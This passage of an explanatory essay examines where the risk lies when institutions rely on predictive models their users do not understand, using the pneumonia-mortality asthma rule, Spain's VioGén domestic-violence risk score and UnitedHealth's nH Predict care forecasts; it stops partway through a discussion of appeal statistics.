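# Trusting predictive models one does not understand in high-stakes decisions: where the risk lies

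## Prediction, decision and the places where risk can enter

A predictive model is a formula or program that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known, such as whether a patient will die, a defendant will miss a court date or a borrower will repay. Hospitals, police forces, courts, insurers and banks use these estimates to decide whom to treat, protect, detain, cover or lend to. Some models are short sums that a nurse could do on paper. Others contain so many adjustable numbers that even their builders cannot explain the result for a given case. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that researchers were already working on diagnostic programs built from patient data in the early 1960s.

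Decisions based on predictive models that their users do not understand sometimes harm people. The harm can start at several points between the collection of the data and the recording of the outcome. This section follows a single decision to show where those points are.

### From the data to the recorded outcome

Cooper and colleagues wanted to know which pneumonia patients a doctor could safely treat at home. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and mildly ill patients are usually more comfortable at home. The data covered 14,199 adults who fitted the study, drawn from a commercial database of 78 hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 facts to use about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood chemistry, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. Each record also showed whether the patient died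 in hospital, as about 11% did. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and kept the other 4,352 for testing. In most cases, training meant that a program adjusted the model until its estimates fitted the known outcomes.

What such data records depends partly on why it was collected. In the pneumonia database, a zero could mean that a test result was normal or that the medical record did not mention one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that institutions collect most of their data for administration, and that this can change what a model predicts. Widely used tools for finding patients who need extra care actually predict future medical costs, because the available records show what patients were billed rather than how much care they needed.

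The model outputs a risk score for each case. If X stands for the facts about a patient, and Y equals 1 when the patient dies, the score is an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of death among patients with those facts. Institutions often group the scores into levels such as low, medium and high.

Discrimination, one of two measures of how good the scores are, is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a model gives scores of 40% and 15% to two patients who die, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three who live. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived, and the patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would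 give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

A model is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 20% risk of death each, about 40 of them will die. If only 20 die, the model overestimates the risk twofold at that level. The AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example above would leave it at 0.83.

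The difference matters as soon as somebody acts on the predicted risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart risk on the records of two million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. But if doctors treated everyone above a 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

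That 20% line is a threshold, the score at which an institution acts differently. Liu and colleagues note that people can choose it to fit a budget or by judging which errors are worse. The pneumonia project is an example of the second. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, built sets of if-then rules that labelled patients low or high risk, and varied how heavily the program weighted a death among patients labelled low risk relative to a survivor labelled high risk. The results on the 4,352 test patients were as follows.

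| Weight on a death labelled "low risk" | Patients labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Share of all labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 (98.9%) | 422 (9.8%) | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 (67.2%) | 88 (3.0%) | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 (34.9%) | 15 (1.0%) | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 (6.6%) | 1 (0.3%) | 16.9% |

The clinicians wanted about 1% deaths in the low-risk group, which points to a weight of 30. At that setting the rules mislabel more than half of all patients, nearly always by calling a survivor high risk. The most accurate setting would have assigned 422 patients who died to the group meant for home treatment.

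The score then goes to a person. In the Pittsburgh plan, a doctor who was unsure about home treatment would consult the model but could depart from its recommendation, which is called an override. The doctor then admits the patient or sends them home with a prescription, and someone eventually records whether the patient lived. That record describes what happened after the doctor's decision. If it is used to help train the next model, earlier decisions shape later predictions, creating a feedback loop.

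### Why a user may not understand the model

A model is opaque when its user cannot see how it works. In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds the formula to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of training, since reading code or statistics is a specialist skill that most doctors, judges and police officers do not have. The third is complexity, where the calculation has so many interacting parts that no one can follow it, even with the necessary skills and full access.

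Disclosing a model removes secrecy but does not make a complex model easier to understand. The pneumonia project, where nothing was kept secret, shows this. Its neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections training adjusts, had about 600 adjustable numbers. The builders had all of them, yet Cooper and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to tell what a trained network had learned by inspecting it. They converted another of their models, which needed nine facts and ten numbers, into a paper version. Even a model that small can be opaque to a doctor unfamiliar with logistic regression, the standard statistical formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability.

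### Following advice, and following silence

People who cannot check a model's reasoning can often still check its conclusion against other evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, without using available contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission and omission. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, defines a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

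Much of the early research on both errors took place in the cockpit. A pilot commits the first error by shutting down a healthy engine because a faulty automatic checklist recommends it, even though the instruments point to the other engine. A pilot commits the second by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter is in plain view. In Skitka's simulated flights, students with an automated monitor missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who had only the gauges, although those with the monitor did better over the whole task.

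Automation bias, by definition, requires that contrary evidence be available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to contradict it has made an error but shown no bias, and that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can also fall outside the concept. They distinguish a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. The weak form resembles carelessness and is easier to correct by telling people to pay attention. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even though it outperforms them.

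### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known story about the pneumonia project, which does not appear in its 1997 paper. Rich Caruana had worked on the original study. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

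The pattern in the records was real, though any doctor would find it odd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model that gave them low risk scores was correctly predicting what had happened to patients like them.

Suppose 5 of every 100 asthmatics die when they go to intensive care and 20 of every 100 would die at home. A model trained on the hospital records would give them a risk score of 5%, which is perfectly calibrated and below the 11% average. But the score was meant for choosing who goes home. If a hospital sent asthmatics home because of it, they would lose the treatment that made their score low, and 20 of every 100 would die instead of the predicted 5.

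In Liu and colleagues' notation, Y(hospital) is what happens to a patient in hospital and Y(home) is what happens to the same patient at home. The records could only support estimates of P(Y(hospital) = 1 | X), the risk of death given hospital care, but the decision also required P(Y(home) = 1 | X). Cooper and colleagues knew this and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That assumption is reasonable for many patients, but it is false for asthmatics if the intensive-care explanation is right.

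Testing on the held-back records could not have revealed the problem, because those 4,352 patients had been in hospital too. On those records, the asthma rule improves a model's discrimination and calibration. All eight of the 1997 models did well on this kind of test. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. A trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical because some very sick people would have to stay at home.

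The neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, though the gap was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients described above. If the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it too. The team could have repaired that, for instance by retraining without the asthmatics, but it rejected the networks for use on patients because it could not tell what other such patterns they had learned. If pregnant women also received prompt and aggressive care, for example, a network would score them as safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

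The asthma case only partly supports the view that readable models are safe, because someone with enough medical knowledge still has to examine them and notice surprising patterns. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a more flexible readable model, which draws a separate risk curve for each fact. They found the asthma pattern again and two more like it: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. The 1990s team also had readable models but had not recognised either of these two patterns.

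In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says a pneumonia model with the asthma pattern is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

Models newer than those of the 1990s have the same problem. In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fall in cholesterol for members of a large American cohort and used several machine-learning models to predict how the risk of cardiovascular death would change. Models without built-in medical constraints predicted a higher risk for 46% to 100% of the patients, whereas randomised trials show that lowering cholesterol reduces the risk. The error probably comes from the records again, because doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people already at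 high risk, and serious illness itself lowers cholesterol.

### Three candidate answers

The asthma rule was never applied to a patient, so the case does not show who or what would have been at fault if it had been. US bank regulators use the term "model risk" for possible harm from wrong or misused model outputs, but the term does not identify who or what is at fault either.

One answer is that the risk lies in the model. On this view, the asthma rule was a defect, and the fix is better data, medical constraints, readable formulas and stricter testing before release. If that is right, replacing a bad model with a better one should reduce the harm even when nothing else changes.

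Another possibility is that the risk lies in the users. A doctor who sees a low risk score can also see asthma in the patient's chart and knows what asthma does to the lungs, but may stop using that knowledge. If the risk lies there, whether the same model does harm should depend on its users' training, time and accountability.

The remaining answer is that the risk lies in how the model and its users are connected: which outcome someone chose to predict, where the threshold is set, what action a score triggers, and whether that action changes the conditions under which the prediction was true. Such harm could persist even with an accurate model and attentive users, because it would not come from errors by either.

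## Spain's police risk score for domestic violence

Spanish police have used a risk score since July 2007 to decide how closely to protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. The interior ministry built the system, VioGén (short for *violencia de género*, gender violence), after a 2004 law against such violence. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. Each case links one woman to one man, so a woman who reports two men has two cases. At the end of November 2026, police were following 106,553 active cases, 22 of them at the highest level of risk, according to Europa Press' *VioGén registra 106.553 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026).

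### From 35 answers to a level

The officer who takes a woman's report fills in a form. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, which the officer marks as present or absent: whether the man used a weapon, for example, or whether she has told him she wants to leave. A program then adds up a fixed weight for every indicator that is present. If xᵢ is 1 when indicator i is present and 0 when it is absent, and wᵢ is its weight, the risk score is

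S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

and the program converts S into one of five levels, from negligible to extreme.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes how the designers chose the weights for an earlier version, VPR4.0. They followed 3,907 women who had reported violence between 24 September and 1 December 2015, checking until 29 April 2016 who was attacked again. They built the formula on 60% of the cases and tested it on the other 40%. Each indicator's weight came from its odds ratio, the odds of a new attack when the indicator is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The designers then doubled the weights of 12 indicators linked to homicide, such as death threats and extreme jealousy, and set the weight of a thirteenth, mental disorder in the man, at 3. They estimated that using weights raised the AUROC by only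 about 0.02.

These were the VPR4.0 cut-offs, with the share of active cases at each level in two years. Police were using a newer form by 2021.

| Level | VPR4.0 score | Active cases, 2015 | Active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.353 | 68.05% | 45.30% |
| Low | up to 21.886 | 26.11% | 41.82% |
| Medium | up to 34.715 | 5.63% | 12.02% |
| High | up to 45.284 | 0.19% | 0.83% |
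| Extreme | above 45.284 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The designers wanted few women who faced another attack to score below the first cut-off, even if that meant many false alarms, and most serious cases to score above the lower levels. They also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them. González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, give a somewhat different account, in which the cut-offs reproduce the proportions that experts had assigned to each level in a pilot study. On either account, "medium" marks a band of scores whose width depended partly on how many women the designers expected to find in it, rather than a particular probability of attack.

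Police resources influenced where VioGén's designers set its cut-offs, and could do so again whenever the form is revised. Between revisions the cut-offs are fixed, so a budget cut changes how well police can protect the women at each risk level but doesn't change their scores. The share of active cases at medium or above also rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Eticas's conclusion that VioGén gives out only as many extreme scores as police funding allows, so that budget cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection.

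### What a level changes

The risk level determines what the police must do. The protocol now in force, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), has four levels instead of five. These are its main measures, and each level also includes those of the levels below it.

| Level | Main police measures added | Next review within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, advice on self-protection, contact by phone or in person as resources allow | 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
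| Medium | Occasional random checks at her home, her workplace and her children's school; an escort to court where there may be a risk | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for a tracking device on him | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

The intervals were the same under the 2019 rules, except that every low-risk case had a 60-day review. Police can also end follow-up of a low-risk case by making it inactive if no court order is in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first contact the woman at least once and do a new assessment.

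When Eticas audited the system in 2022, officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, and the 2025 protocol keeps that rule. The rule prevents an officer who does not believe a woman from reducing her protection. When the formula underestimates the danger, an officer has to notice and raise the level.

### How often officers override the score

Officers seldom do so. They are usually said to leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure Eticas takes from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also dates it to a 2014 study. In 2024, officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, but the article cites no newer study. The figure is therefore probably more than a decade old, and the form has changed since.

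Eticas interprets officers' 95% acceptance rate as a sign that they defer to the system instead of using their own judgement. Eticas may be right, but the rate alone cannot establish this. If the formula assigned the right risk level 95% of the time, officers with perfect judgement would also accept 95% of its scores. And where officers may only raise a level, they have to accept scores they think are too high, so some may accept a score they disagree with. To measure automation bias, one has to know which scores were wrong, as researchers do when they deliberately give radiologists bad advice.

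There is still reason to suspect that officers defer to the score. Eticas cites a 2020 observation by Estévez Mendoza that officers relied more on the automated level when the pandemic increased their workload. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. At the time of the audit, about 27,000 officers took part in monitoring, and only 2,000 of them specialised in gender violence. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggested to the newspaper that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's output. For VioGén, this would also supply the missing data on how often officers disagree with the score and which of the two turns out to be right.

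Judges also see the score, because it is included in the police file they receive. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, reported that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a court case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in a gender violence court in Málaga, told the BBC that the score is one element among several and that she sometimes grants orders to women at negligible or low risk. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said that nobody has systematically studied how the score influences police or courts.

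### An audit without the data

VioGén's formula is simple enough to work out on paper, so it is opaque mostly because it is kept secret. In 2018, Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, which the ministry did not accept. Eticas then examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the assessment, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed a public judicial record of killings.

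More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third (35%) did not know their risk level. The women came from a single support network, and Eticas says the results do not generalise. The results do show how wrong answers can enter the sum and make the score wrong even if the formula is correct.

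The statistical part of the audit is weaker. Eticas found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported their partner, and counted the 71 without a protection order as false negatives of VioGén. But judges grant protection orders, and the data contained no VioGén scores. Eticas also said that murdered women without children had systematically received lower scores than mothers. The data show only that 6 of 21 childless women had a protection order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. With so few childless women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten.

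The ministry's head of gender violence research, Juan José López Ossorio, dismissed the audit, asking the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" This is a fair objection to the audit's statistics, but the ministry itself withheld the data. López Ossorio worries that an outside audit could endanger the women on file and compromise police procedures.

### What 55 of 98 shows

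The New York Times provided better evidence on scores. Its reporters went through reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022, and found the VioGén risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The score did better than chance, even though 56%, read as an error rate, looks worse than a coin toss. The lower levels held 83% of active cases when the newspaper wrote, so a score that carried no information would have put about 81 of the 98 deaths there. The actual number was 55. The other 43 deaths came from the remaining 17% of cases, so the death rate at medium risk and above was nearly four times the rate below it.

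The next table shows how much this could improve if cases were ranked better. It assumes 300 homicides in a million cases, since about 0.03% of reported victims were killed after a VioGén assessment. It also assumes that the highest-scoring 15% of cases are rated medium risk or above, which is about the current share, and that the scores of the women who die and the scores of the others follow bell curves of equal width.

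| AUROC | Homicides among 850,000 low-risk cases | Homicides among 150,000 higher-risk cases | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 255 (85%) | 45 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 185 (62%) | 115 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 132 (44%) | 168 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 66 (22%) | 234 | 20 |

Even with a score that ranks well by the standards of the field, with an AUROC of 0.80, 44% of the deaths would fall in the low group. This is because the group is so large that a very small risk for each woman adds up. Moving everyone in it to a higher level would extend protection to about 6,500 women for each homicide among them. The observed share, 56%, lies between the rows for 0.70 and 0.80, so on these assumptions the record is consistent with a score that ranks moderately well.

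The comparison is rough, though. Police change risk levels as they review cases, so the mix of levels among active cases may differ from the mix at first assessment. The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. If protection saves lives at the higher levels, it also lowers the death rate there, and the score ranks cases better than the record suggests.

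In 2019 the designers added a second scale to the form to predict homicide. According to their results, quoted by Eticas, the scale flagged 84% of homicides and did not flag 60% of other cases, with an AUROC of 0.80. In their study, 19% of the flagged cases were homicides, which implies that homicides made up about a tenth of the sample. Among a million real cases with 300 homicides, the same scale would flag 252 of the homicides and about 400,000 other cases, or about one homicide in every 1,600 flags. The ministry adds the resulting warning for judges, labelled "special relevance", only to cases at medium risk or above.

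### What the arithmetic does not excuse

Police cannot pick out most murders in advance because murders are rare. Repeat violence, the main thing the score predicts, is common, so rarity does not explain the score's errors there. By the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported another attack. A woman told that her risk is "low" may not realise that this means about a one in seven chance of another attack, and counting unreported attacks would raise that figure.

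The arithmetic also leaves out the risk level's own effect on how much protection the police give. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack and regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén put her at low risk, the police accepted that, and she went home without further protection. She won a restraining order a few days later, but by her family's account he largely ignored it and moved into a flat less than 500 metres away. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after her report. A higher level would have brought checks on his movements, though nobody can know whether they would have saved her.

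In Hemid's case, the inputs may have been more at fault than the formula. Neighbours told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, said the same. Hemid herself had been tired and wanted to end her police interview. Luz, a woman from a village in the south, repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell everything to officers she knew personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

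The medium level has a similar problem. Lina, from Benalmádena, went to the police in January 2025 and was rated medium risk. A court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key. Police had to follow up within 30 days for medium risk and within a week for high risk, so only the higher rating would have guaranteed her a follow-up before she died.

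### The ministry's defence

The ministry's two main arguments are that homicide is rare, which the table above largely supports, and that VioGén works. Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and the ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that the system has helped to reduce violence against women. Belén Crego, who heads the ministry's work on gender violence, also points to a fall of more than 20% in such killings since the statistics began, as La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports.

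These figures compare the years before with the years after, and much else changed in Spain over that time, including other measures brought in by the 2004 law. If more women now report less severe violence, the share of cases with a repeat attack would fall even if police did nothing differently. The fall might also be due mostly to police attention in general rather than to how the score distributes it. López Ossorio says there is no doubt that police protection substantially lowers a woman's risk once she has reported a man. That could be true even with a much worse score, as long as police still protected the women.

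The system also reaches only some of the women at risk. Of the 990 women killed by current or former partners between 2007 and 2024, VioGén had scored 247. Nobody had reported the others to the police.

### Why nobody can fully check the score

The 3,907 women in the 2015–16 sample were under police protection while the designers counted new attacks. Their records therefore show how often women with certain answers were attacked again under that protection. The police need to know how often they would be attacked without it. The pneumonia records had the same limitation, because they covered only patients in hospital.

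Suppose 40 of every 100 women whose partner has a weapon would suffer another attack if police did nothing, against 20 of every 100 other women. Police watch the first group closely and halve their risk. Both groups then have a recorded rate of 20 attacks per 100 women, and a formula fitted to these records would give the weapon no weight. If police then relaxed their watch on the first group, attacks on those women would rise back to 40 per 100.

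López Ossorio said in El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) that some indicators will probably have to be dropped in the current reform because they are no longer statistically important. Some of these may have stopped mattering. Others may look unimportant because officers respond to them well, and no one can tell which are which from the case records alone.

The usual solution is a hold-out group, cases that an institution deliberately handles without the model's advice. González-Prieto and colleagues, one of whom worked in the ministry, rule out a control group on legal and moral grounds, because police cannot choose to do nothing when they suspect danger. They write that when no attack follows, either the protection worked or the prediction of danger was wrong, and that the lack of ground truth "prevents any true validation of the model". They add that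 any policy programme succeeds if crime falls, whatever the cause. That standard may satisfy a government, but it does not help anyone decide whether to keep this formula or replace it.

The same paper proposes a replacement, a machine-learning model trained on more than 40,000 reports. The model classifies new cases by their similarity to typical past ones. On a measure devised for the paper, which rewards identifying women who suffered repeated attacks, it scored 1.59 out of 3, against 1.18 for VioGén. But the model learned from the same records, made while police were protecting the women, so it has the same problem.

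The sample also contained almost no information about homicide. At a rate of 0.03%, a group of 3,907 women would include about one homicide, and the follow-up lasted only five to seven months. The designers therefore had to rely on expert judgement for the indicators of lethal danger.

### The 2025 protocol and the next one

The ministry's new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolished the negligible risk level, partly because some women classified that way later suffered attacks, which could be serious. To address other known weaknesses, it requires officers to tell a woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to try to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives. The final decision formally rests with the officer. The system does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs do not change while it is in use.

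Of 104,770 active cases on 31 October 2025, 89,006 (85%) were rated low risk, 14,753 medium, 988 high and 23 extreme, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). In January 2026 a 33-year-old woman rated low risk was murdered in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga, and the system drew renewed criticism. El País reported that month that officials planned to add digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children to the form in 2026. Officials described strangulation as the main indicator of lethal violence where there has been physical violence. Escarraman had reported strangulation ten years earlier, when VioGén rated her risk as negligible.

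The new protocol was still in preparation in December 2026. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry, by then part of a caretaker government, had analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government would have to bring the protocol into force. Studying murders can show what the killers had in common, but to weight those traits the designers also need to know how often they appear in the roughly 100,000 cases where nobody dies.

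## An insurer's forecast of how long patients need care

VioGén's rules let a police officer raise a woman's risk level when the score looks too low. Other employers may penalize staff for departing from a model. Reporters say this happened at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. Its managers set a target for keeping patients' stays in nursing facilities close to the number of days forecast by a program called nH Predict. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over the program, and the company denies using it to decide what to pay for.

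### A forecast in days

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, now belong to Medicare Advantage plans. The private insurers that run these plans must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers, but they receive a fixed payment per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. Care after a hospital stay is expensive. In 2022 a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recovering from a fall or a stroke get nursing and therapy, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Thirty days of visits at home cost about $1,907.

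nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients. From the similar ones it forecasts what care the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end. This description comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), in which the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs sue UnitedHealth. The company's own description is similar. Its subsidiary Optum, which bought naviHealth in 2020, told Becker's, for *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool takes account of a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities.

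Such a database shows how long similar patients stayed, but the insurer has to decide how long this patient needs care. Some of the earlier stays probably ended because the patient could not afford more. Traditional Medicare, for example, charges patients a share of the cost after day 20 and covers at most 100 days. Even if every earlier stay had matched the patient's need, the average would be too short for many people. If half of a group need 14 days and half need 24, the average is 19, and an insurer that stops paying after 19 days leaves half the group five days short.

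### From the forecast to the last paid day

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, went into a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Ross and Herman (2023) opened their investigation for the health news site STAT with her case. The Senate subcommittee obtained a naviHealth document with the same forecast, apparently for the same patient.

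Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old UnitedHealth member, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall in the spring of 2022 and went into a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Healthcare Dive reports that his family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In November 2023, his estate and the family of another patient who had died sued, alleging that his doctors had advised against ending the rehabilitation and attributing the cut-off to nH Predict. Neither report gives the number of days that the program forecast for him, so Walter's case shows the link between forecast and cut-off more directly.

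A patient whose coverage ends can go home, pay, or appeal to an independent review organisation. *Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) recounts the lawsuit's account of Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, who collapsed with a blood disorder in December 2023. She moved from hospital to a skilled nursing facility on 18 December, where her doctor prescribed a month of therapy. UnitedHealth ended her coverage after 10 days. She lost her appeal on 29 December, although she allegedly could not eat solid food, walk without help or say more than a few words. She could not afford to keep paying for the facility and went home on 3 January. She fell on 6 January, and on 9 January emergency room doctors found a severe brain bleed. No court has yet tested these allegations.

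### A target of 1%

In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth aimed that year to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of the investigation, describes employees who had to follow the forecasts almost exactly or face dismissal. The plaintiffs repeat this and also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from a forecast, whether or not the patient needed more care. They make part of that allegation "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

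One per cent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours. STAT describes the target as overall, so it may have applied to many patients' total rather than to each patient, but that would leave little more room. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with forecasts of 17 days each, or 340 days in all. The target allows a difference of 3.4 days, so if one patient needs an extra week, the coordinator misses it unless others leave early.

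A coordinator who ends a patient's stay to keep their job, despite believing the patient needs more care, is not showing automation bias. They understand the contrary evidence, but their employer penalizes acting on it. Training people to question a machine's advice would not help them, but dropping the target might. Under such a target, how often staff agree with the forecasts is no more informative than how often Spanish officers accept VioGén's scores.

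Optum replied that "claims that naviHealth is used to make adverse benefit or coverage decisions are false" and that qualified physicians make these decisions under Medicare guidance. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff, patients and families plan the next step in care. These statements address who signs a denial, but not what happens before a case reaches that person. A medical director may judge every case on its merits while managers use the forecast to choose which cases the director sees and when. This is an inference, but it would make both the company's statement and STAT's reporting true.

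The Senate documents show how a tool can affect denials even when a clinician makes each decision. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, tested a different program, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and denials more frequent. The company's minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, or reviewers may have deferred to the program. The company could have checked by having clinicians review the extra denials again without knowing the program's output.

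UnitedHealthcare's refusals also rose after naviHealth took over managing post-hospital care. The company refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year, while its refusal rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. But UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, and other automation projects were under way at the same time. The subcommittee wrote that the figures were troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion. They are better evidence of how naviHealth managed care than of how good its forecasts were.

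### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knows that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and many news reports have repeated the figure. It is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed, and the plaintiffs again state it on information and belief. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their footnote cites an analysis of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests in 2024, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF.

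Appeals reveal little about the denials that nobody appealed. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose an appeal succeeds exactly when the denial was wrong. Then the share of all denials that were wrong is between a × r, if every unappealed denial was right, and a × r + (1 − a), if every unappealed denial was wrong.

The table applies this to the plaintiffs' figures, the KFF figures and two federal reviews published in June 2026. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026)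 gives the shares appealed for the two costlier kinds of facility.

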